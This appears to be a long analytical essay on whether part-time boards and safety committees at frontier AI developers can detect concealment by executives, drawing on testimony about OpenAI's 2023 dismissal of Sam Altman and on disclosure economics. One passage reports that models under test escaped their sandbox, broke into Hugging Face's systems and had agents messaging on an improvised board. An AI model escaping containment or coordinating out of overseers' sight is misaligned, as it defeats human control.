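# Can part-time boards detect and act on concealment by AI executives?

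## Who the overseers are and what executives can keep from them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each has executives, who run the company full-time, and a board of directors, which supervises the executives and can replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have added committees and trusts to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Most members of these boards, committees and trusts serve part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from the executives they supervise. Despite their formal powers, they might not notice an executive hiding something important from them, or be able to do anything lasting about it.

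### Boards, parents and trusts

OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board either manages the corporation or directs others who do. Boards of large companies nearly always leave the management to others. They choose the chief executive, approve the biggest decisions and look at the results, while the chief executive hires the staff and runs everything else. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove them without giving a reason. Authority therefore passes from shareholders to directors to the chief executive to the staff. Information travels back up the same chain, and most of it passes through the chief executive's office before reaching the board.

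Some directors are also executives. Sam Altman is both OpenAI's chief executive and a member of its board, and Dario Amodei holds the same two positions at Anthropic. An outside director has no job at the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, contains a typical test of independence. It requires that a director not be an employee or a manager and have no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgment. The company's board decides who passes. Such a test screens for conflicts of interest but doesn't address how much time a director has. For example, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, also runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). A "part-time overseer" is a director, committee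 member or trustee who supervises a company without working in it full-time.

Part-time overseers have to take a good deal on trust. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and few people would join a board without this protection. But it also means that a director who believes a false report in good faith runs little legal risk, so the law puts only weak pressure on directors to check what they are told.

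The first of three legal forms that complicate the basic picture is the nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no owners to pay, and its board owes its duty to a charitable purpose. When a nonprofit controls a company, that board picks the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the business that sells ChatGPT, in this way. The two boards are legally separate, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also took a seat on the Group's board after the October 2025 restructuring.

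OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but the public has very little means of making them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to individual members of the public because of the stated benefit, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. To sue, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

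The shareholder at the top of the chain can also be a trust with voting rights. Trustees hold property for someone else's benefit or, less often, for a purpose, and that property can be shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written in preparation for selling shares to the public, its trust's shares have no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder business. They serve mainly to elect and remove certain directors.

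A "safety board" is any body with formal power over a developer's safety decisions, whether a full board, a board committee or a trust. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety and security across the company and can halt the release of a model. Its newest member is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also advises a US government agency. The Foundation announced his appointment in September 2026.

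The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. They are one step further removed from the company's decisions than the SSC is, because they choose the directors but do not oversee the company themselves.

The SSC depends on management for at least part of its information. When OpenAI set up the committee in its present form, it said company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to help with oversight.

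### What counts as concealment

Concealment means withholding, delaying or misstating facts that the overseers need for a decision that is theirs to make. The simplest form is silence about an event, such as a launch. For example, a developer might start selling a new AI agent in one country as a trial, and its directors might first read about it in a newspaper. Nobody lied to the directors, but because nobody told them anything, they had no statement to check.

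Delay is harder to spot, because the board does eventually get the information. Suppose testers find on a Monday that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen. The board approves the model's release on Thursday, and the directors receive the test result a week later, in an appendix. Anyone who later reviews the files will find that management reported everything. They can detect the delay only by checking the dates, and they must also know when the testers finished.

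An executive may also misstate whether a review was required. For example, a director might ask about a modified model, and the executive might reply that it did not need the company's safety review when the company's rules required one. This ought to be the easiest form of concealment to prove, since one document or one call to the review team could settle it. But the director has to think of checking, and she has no obvious reason to after being told that no review was needed.

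Finally, an executive can tell different people different things. For example, a chief executive might tell a director that the head of research is happy with a launch date, and tell the head of research that the board insists on it. Both accounts sound plausible. The contradiction would come to light if the two talked, but outside directors and employees may have few occasions to do so.

People can conceal only what they know. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed-off test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance. Failing to report an unrecognised danger may be a serious error, but it is not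 concealment. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it, which looks like a misjudgment.

Not For Private Gain could not establish from public information whether anyone had told the SSC about OpenAI's earlier sandboxing failures. If executives knew of those failures, saw that they were relevant to the committee's decisions and said nothing, their silence would meet the definition of concealment. No public evidence shows that they did this. A less clear case is an executive who suspects bad news and arranges not to hear it, for instance by asking staff not to put results in writing. It seems right to count this as concealment when the suspicion is strong, though it would be very hard to prove.

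Executives also leave things out for good reasons. A developer may run thousands of tests on a model, and a director who received every result would be hardly better informed than one who received none, so someone has to select. Under the definition, selection becomes concealment when it leaves out a fact the overseers needed for a decision of their own. But the first person to judge what they need is the executive, who may have something to hide. Overseers can narrow that discretion by specifying in advance what they must see and when. For example, they could require every test in which a model crosses a stated danger threshold to be reported within two days. An executive who left out such a result could no longer explain it as ordinary selection. An enforceable entitlement of this kind is an "information right".

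### Four steps from a signal to a lasting decision

For part-time overseers to defeat concealment, four things have to happen in order:

1. A signal reaches the overseers.
2. They come to believe it.
3. They decide to act.
4. The decision holds.

In each of four versions of the pathogen test example, the model goes out on the date the chief executive wanted. In the first, the testers tell only their manager, who tells only the chief executive, so the board hears nothing. In the second, a tester writes to a director, but the chief executive replies that the test was badly designed and the tester bears a grudge. The director has no expert of her own to ask, so she lets the matter drop. In the third, the directors believe the tester but disagree about what to do. A Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, and some of them may think a row with a successful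 chief executive would do more damage than one late report. In the fourth, the directors vote to halt the release but give way under pressure from investors, staff and business partners.

In real cases, oversight has stalled at different stages. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies a week after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They argued that people who work on safety see risks first, and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their readers then had to decide how much of the letter to believe, and the three acknowledged in it that other versions of events were circulating. OpenAI's directors got much further in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but he was back four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

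A little arithmetic makes the dependence clearer. Let p₁ be the chance that a signal arrives, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the chance of each later step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that oversight works is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 41%. That overall chance can never exceed the chance of the least likely step. If the first three steps each succeed 90% of the time but decisions hold only 10% of the time, oversight works in about 7% of cases, and making the first three steps perfect would raise that to just 10%. These figures are invented, but the structure matters for choosing remedies because a stronger right to information does very little for a board whose decisions do not hold.

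The steps also affect one another. Employees who expect the board to lose may see no point in the risk of speaking up, and directors who expect their decision to be reversed may prefer not to vote. A weakness at the last step can then look to outsiders like a lack of signals at the first.

### What dismissals can teach, and the missing share price

Dismissing a chief executive is the best-recorded action boards take. A listed company has to announce the departure, the press covers it, and researchers can compare the company's profits and share price before and after. A lasting dismissal also requires all four steps: the directors must learn something, believe it, vote, and enforce the vote.

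Milder interventions leave much less trace, so a board that relies on them will appear in a study of dismissals to have done nothing. In 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever had to halt a release or demand changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. The following year, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony, the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions.

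A larger difficulty concerns the information available to ordinary boards. Their companies report profits, which outside auditors check, and listed companies also have a share price. A share price is very convenient for a part-time overseer. It is a single number that is easy to check, and the people who set it have their own money at stake and mostly do not work for the chief executive. A director who knows little about the company's daily business can see from a falling price that something may be wrong, even without knowing what.

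Safety has no comparable figure. Developers test what their models can do and how they behave, but the many results do not add up to one number, and the developer often designs, runs and reports the tests itself. Counting accidents helps little when the worst ones are rare, because a careless but lucky company has the same clean record as a careful one. The PBC form does not provide such a figure either. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring them. It does not have to use an outside standard unless the company's founding document or bylaws require one.

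Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its share price will reflect safety only in part. Anthropic gave the underlying reason when it announced the LTBT in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can often demand terms that compensate them for harm it causes them, but the general public has no contract with the company and no way to make it pay for harm. The share price would move after an accident that brought lawsuits or drove away customers, but it might not respond to a risk that falls mainly on outsiders or that investors have not heard about. Concealment can even improve the financial figures for a while, because delaying a bad result can let a launch go ahead and bring in revenue sooner.

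Slow action by ordinary company boards is therefore stronger evidence about safety boards than prompt action is. If company boards dismiss chief executives promptly when profits fall, that is weak support for thinking that a safety board would notice a hidden test result, because no falling number would prompt it to look. If company boards are slow even with profits and share prices in front of them, that is more worrying for safety boards, which have fewer signals to act on. It is still not conclusive, because the SSC has a narrower subject to watch than a company board does, and some of its members know that subject very well.

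## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and what followed

Most of the sworn evidence about Sam Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, alleged that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The case was not about the dismissal, but Musk's lawyers used the events of November 2023 to attack Altman's honesty. Many of the people involved therefore had to describe those events under oath, either in court or in depositions, which are sworn interviews recorded before a trial. The jury watched parts of several depositions on video, and the court had unsealed other extracts in January.

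Few of these witnesses were neutral. Musk owns a competing AI company and was asking the court to remove Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, had each founded an AI company since leaving. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had given up their OpenAI board seats under the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

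In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, who oversaw it part-time, were Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

### What directors say Altman did not tell them

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of the release (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony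 supports Toner's account less strongly than a neutral witness's would.

The directors found out about Altman's role in OpenAI's startup fund by luck. According to Toner's deposition, extracts of which Heath (2026) published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, other founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman, as Toner understood it, owned the fund. They had been treating him as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. At trial, Musk's lawyers also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake. Altman had said in his deposition that a conflicts committee tracked such dealings.

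Other incidents concerned safety reviews. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that examined models before release. In her deposition McCauley agreed that three incidents involving such reviews had contributed to the dismissal:

- Altman had represented that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a safety review.
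- He had misrepresented the legal department as telling him that a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review.

McCauley was under oath, but she mostly answered yes to the questioning lawyer's descriptions. On GPT-4 Turbo, she added that the directors had seen screenshots. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the Indian release. She said Microsoft had made that release through its Bing search engine. She did not think it posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its own process before its models became more powerful.

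Toner and McCauley also described Altman giving different people different accounts. In April 2023 he emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo leave it over a conflict of interest, because D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to AI models made by OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own frontier models, and Quora did not train any. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Altman agreed to discuss this with D'Angelo. Toner later learned that Altman had either never had the conversation or had only complained that Quora's product used Anthropic's models.

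Something similar happened that autumn, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. McCauley said in her deposition that Altman had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave the board.

Some of the directors' other complaints were about open disagreements. They wanted to add an expert on AI safety to the board and considered several, including Paul Christiano, now a member of the SSC. Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups, and Toner agreed that he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. Altman also told the directors that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the election campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board. The three outside directors objected, and he dropped the idea. Oversight worked in this case because the directors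 heard about the plan beforehand.

In a 2024 podcast interview, which was not under oath, Toner said Altman always had an innocuous explanation for each incident. A director who weighs each incident separately can reasonably accept every explanation. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that after years of this, the four directors who dismissed him decided they could no longer believe what he told them.

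### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Toner testified that a starting point for the dismissal was an approach from Sutskever, who confided some of his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever was an "informant", an employee or executive who tells overseers or outsiders what management has not told them. Unlike most informants, he also had a vote on the board.

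After some discussion, one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

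Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had already taken some of her complaints to Altman himself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which Murati objected to constant changes of priority and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. In her recorded testimony at the trial, she said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her.

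Murati's most specific example concerned a safety review. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When the lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) and other reports. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and that his account did not match Altman's. Murati made sure that the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

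This is the best evidence of dishonesty in the case, because Murati heard the claim herself and then checked it with the person most likely to know. It is still her account of what Altman and Kwon said, and she called the discrepancy between them a "misalignment". An outside director could have asked Kwon the same question, but only after hearing that Altman had made the claim.

Much of the rest of the memo had weaker support. Sutskever knew of one episode firsthand. He said Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. For many other episodes, he relied on Murati. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.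 He also did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had been through a review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

Sutskever told the lawyer that he had since learned no facts that changed his conclusion, though he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

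He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year by then, but his memo relied very heavily on one colleague. The directors also had their own experience with the startup fund and the board seats, and according to Toner they had talked to Murati themselves. But the new evidence about Altman's conduct inside the company came almost entirely from two executives, one of whom had supplied most of the other's material.

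### From Thursday's vote to Tuesday's reversal

On Thursday, November 16, 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They had not warned Altman or Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

The board announced the dismissal on Friday, saying that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he then resigned as president. The directors did not publish the memo or any other evidence, so employees and investors had to take the word of four people, three of whom rarely met most employees or investors.

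McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup", according to the Piedmont Exedra. At a meeting with the directors, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That is a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity's interests ahead of the company's, but it can't have reassured anyone whose job depended on the company.

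The directors also considered merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders take over. Sutskever said these talks happened on Saturday or Sunday and were extremely brief. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, though he did not know which side had proposed it.

Meanwhile the directors were losing Murati's support. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own backing would have done much to legitimise it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also said her complaints about him were entirely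 about management.

These positions are compatible, because an informant can want a chief executive to change his behaviour without wanting him removed. The directors seem not to have established whether Murati wanted Altman to change or to leave before they chose her to replace him.

On Sunday the board said in a statement that it stood by its decision, and that night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Murati's text messages from those hours became exhibits at the trial. In one she told Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for him. In another she wrote that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, so they were evidently willing to share privately the reasons they withheld from the public.

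By Monday, November 20, employees were signing a letter to the board in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft. More than 750 eventually signed. They criticised how the board had carried out the dismissal and said it had undermined OpenAI's mission. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Microsoft had agreed to hire Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to take every OpenAI employee, which made the threat to leave credible.

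The employees also had a lot of money at stake. They owned equity in OpenAI's business, and many were waiting to sell some of it to investors in a planned sale that would fall through if the company collapsed. As Microsoft prepared to hire the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Sutskever denied that he had worried about his own stake. It is hard to tell how much the employees were motivated by money, loyalty to Altman or fear for the company, since each would have led them to sign the letter.

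The board agreed on Tuesday, November 21, to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft, which previously had no place on the board, got a non-voting observer.

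### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman denies deceiving anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the Board", he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He accepted that trust had broken down and that he and the directors had a big difference of opinion. When Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying to or misleading them, he answered that he did not agree. Quartz reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had given him little justification.

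Nadella made a similar complaint. He testified that he had no warning, that a director should have called Microsoft beforehand, and that he could not get clear answers afterwards about the reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He suspected some jealousy. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, so he had a strong reason to want Altman back quickly. But Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, also wanted a fuller justification, so the complaint that the directors explained themselves badly has support from both sides of the dispute.

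After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

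These findings are partly favourable to the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the public statement of November 17 accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, so they had not invented the charge about candour to cover another motive. Taylor told reporters at the time that the review had found the directors had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). He also testified at the trial about how the memberships of OpenAI's nonprofit and business boards overlap.

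The finding that safety was not the reason can be reconciled with McCauley's deposition, in which she named three incidents involving safety reviews. The directors could be alarmed that Altman had misdescribed whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review without believing that the model was dangerous. Their problem was that they could not rely on what he said about safety, which would count as "trust" if their motives were sorted into "trust" and "safety". The finding gives no reason to think that the directors knew of a dangerous product, but it also doesn't show that the matters they thought Altman had misrepresented were unrelated to safety.

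OpenAI published only a press release and a short summary, neither of which described any of the incidents. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for the *New Yorker* in 2026, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that WilmerHale delivered its findings in oral briefings and did not put them in writing. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the briefings, but an unnamed person called this a lie, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. If that person is right, some of the people now supervising Altman have never heard the full findings on why their predecessors dismissed him.

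McCauley also had doubts about Taylor, who sat on the special committee with Summers. She recalled that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and that Taylor may have raised his many connections to Altman as a possible conflict of interest. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. Without a report, outsiders cannot use the quality of the committee's work to judge whether McCauley's worry was justified.

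### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as WMOT (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. The case ended before the jurors considered its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

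The court therefore did not rule on whether Altman had been honest with his board, and it might not have done so even if Musk had sued in time. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust (misusing charitable assets) and unjust enrichment (gaining unfairly from them). Altman's honesty mattered mainly to how much the jury should believe his testimony.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified as an expert on how nonprofit boards normally behave. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. But according to Murati, the model did get its review. Schizer's opinion is therefore useful only for the narrower point that a false statement about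 a review is serious in itself, and it still assumes that Altman made such a statement.

### How far the board got

Warning signs reached the directors late and by unreliable routes. They heard about ChatGPT from social media and about the startup fund because of a dinner conversation. Sutskever, a fellow board member with far better access to the company, kept his concerns to himself for at least a year because he expected a vote against Altman to fail. He testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became possible after several directors left. A right to request information would not have helped much with his silence, since the other directors would not have known what to ask for.

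The board's record on belief is harder to judge. The four directors came to believe the evidence, and they did not need proof to a criminal standard to decide that they no longer trusted their chief executive. But they skipped checks that might have made their case convincing to other people, because every extra interview raised the chance that Altman would hear of the discussions and act first. Their case was too thin, or at least too secret, to persuade anyone else whose support they needed.

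The vote itself succeeded, with four directors out of six. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The dismissal did not last. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way, and WilmerHale's findings suggest that the other directors misjudged the reaction just as badly. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, according to California Insider. The board's lasting gains were modest. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, when OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and strengthened its policy on conflicts of interest.

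It remains open whether the dismissal was a false alarm, meaning that Altman had concealed nothing material, and the answer differs between incidents. Murati's evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is the strongest, but Altman made that statement to her and the model got its review, so it is better evidence of dishonesty than of concealment from the board. The directors plainly say that they heard nothing about the ChatGPT launch beforehand, but it is less clear that it needed their approval. The startup fund comes closest to material concealment. The directors had to decide who counted as independent, Altman's stake in the fund bore directly on that, and by Toner's account he had not told them about it. Altman denies any intent to deceive, and he may have thought the stake did not matter. WilmerHale's interviews probably cover the point, but OpenAI has not released them.

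## The view that part-time boards cannot see through management

Much of what OpenAI's directors learned about Altman came through luck or from two executives, and they might easily have learned very little. Some management scholars think boards are normally in this position, however honest and able the directors are. In *Are boards designed to fail?*, a review of research on company boards, Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues (2016) argue that it is implausible that boards, as companies now build them, can monitor executives effectively.

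### Limits on time, attention and access

Earlier research mostly asked whether directors had the motive and skill to monitor a company, but Boivie and colleagues asked whether they could obtain the necessary information, make sense of it and share it with one another. They found ten barriers to this, relating to individual directors, the board as a group or the company. According to IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance*, these range from the size of the board to the complexity of the firm. They can arise even when nobody behaves badly. "We do not believe boards are naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent," Aguilera said in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, and she blamed the way companies structure their boards.

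Suppose that each outside director works five hours a week for the company and the chief executive works sixty. Eight such directors together work forty hours, less than the chief executive alone, and they spend many of those hours reading the same papers, which the chief executive's staff wrote. Corporate Board Member reported that 60% of directors said their boards had increased the time they spend on risk oversight over the past two years. But extra hours help directors study what they are given more than they help them reach other sources, since a director can read twice as many reports without meeting anyone who would contradict them.

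The argument is weaker for a board that has only one subject to watch. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argued that a director can monitor an area well if he or she is independent, knows the area, and has the time and motivation to monitor it. A board may need only one or a few such directors for each area. On OpenAI's SSC, knowledge is probably easier to find than time. Boivie and colleagues wrote a review with a conceptual model, and they give good reasons to expect boards to fail but no estimate of how often boards do.

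Even a director with expertise and time cannot ask about a test she has never heard of. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether someone in her position can work out that something is missing.

### What overseers can infer from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box of zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyers know he knows. He cannot lie, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", the buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven apples he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He gains nothing by being vague, so he might as well give the number.

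The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose the directors know that the developer has graded a new model's usefulness for making pathogens from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). An executive whose model got a 1 will report it, so the directors will take silence to mean a grade between 2 and 5. An executive whose model got a 2 will then report it too, to keep the directors from assuming a worse grade. Executives with a 3 then have the same reason to report, followed by those with a 4, so the directors can infer a 5 from silence. They learn the grade in every case, even if they have no power to demand it.

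Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom noted that the buyer must be able to detect withholding, which amounts to being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modelling the case where the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman has, but did not do so himself.

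Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of them, which Gao and Lu (2024) built on, assumes that outsiders are unsure whether an executive has any information to disclose. An executive with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

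A small example shows how well he can hide. Suppose that a test comes out good or bad with equal chance, and that the executive reports good results and hides bad ones. The overseers think that the developer ran the test with probability q. They hear nothing in two situations. Either nobody ran the test, which has probability 1 − q, or somebody ran it and the result was bad, which has probability 0.5q. Together these come to 1 − 0.5q, so the chance that silence hides a bad result is

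0.5q / (1 − 0.5q).

If q is 0.4, the chance that a silent executive is hiding a bad result is 25%. Overseers who confronted the executive every time they heard nothing would be wrong three times out of four, and they would soon stop. If q is 0.9, the chance is 82%, and silence should alarm them. If q is 1, meaning they are certain that the test took place, the chance is 100%, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result. Except in that last case, an executive with a bad result prefers silence, because disclosure would remove the overseers' remaining doubt.

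The directors may also be wrong about q, the probability that the developer has run the test. Suppose the developer runs it nine times in ten, but the directors think it happens four times in ten. Silence will then hide bad news 82% of the time, while the directors believe it does so only 25% of the time. An executive can therefore protect himself without saying anything false about a result, by letting the directors believe that such tests are rare. OpenAI's directors apparently didn't think there was anything to ask about the startup fund, so for them q was close to zero.

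Limited attention makes this worse. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer scores a model on 1,000 tests, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the directors have time to look at only ten. The developer can show them the ten best, which will all be around 99 or higher, although the average is 50. Directors who know there were 1,000 tests can allow for the selection. If they think there were only 20, they will expect the lowest of the best ten to be about 52, so ten scores of around 99 will look excellent.

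Defenders of boards have a good answer to the silence problem, because it is fairly easy to fix. Overseers can be suspicious of a missing result without knowing what it was, as long as they know it exists, and they could learn that from a list of tests drawn up in advance. The example also leaves out punishment. If an executive gains 10 by hiding a bad result and would lose 60 if exposed, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to make him disclose, because his expected loss of 12 exceeds the gain.

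The assumption that executives stay silent but never lie is harder to repair. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo concerns a false statement, which the board could not have caught by drawing inferences from silence. Grossman's solution for sellers was a guarantee, because buyers can assume that a seller who refuses to guarantee a claim is lying. A board could similarly ask for important claims in writing and dismiss an executive who makes a false one, but that only deters executives who think someone might check.

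Directors must also be willing to act on the inference. In the apple example, buyers protect themselves by paying less, but a director has to tell a chief executive she works with that she takes his silence as bad news. He will often have an innocent explanation that is true.

### Why executives may tell a tougher board less

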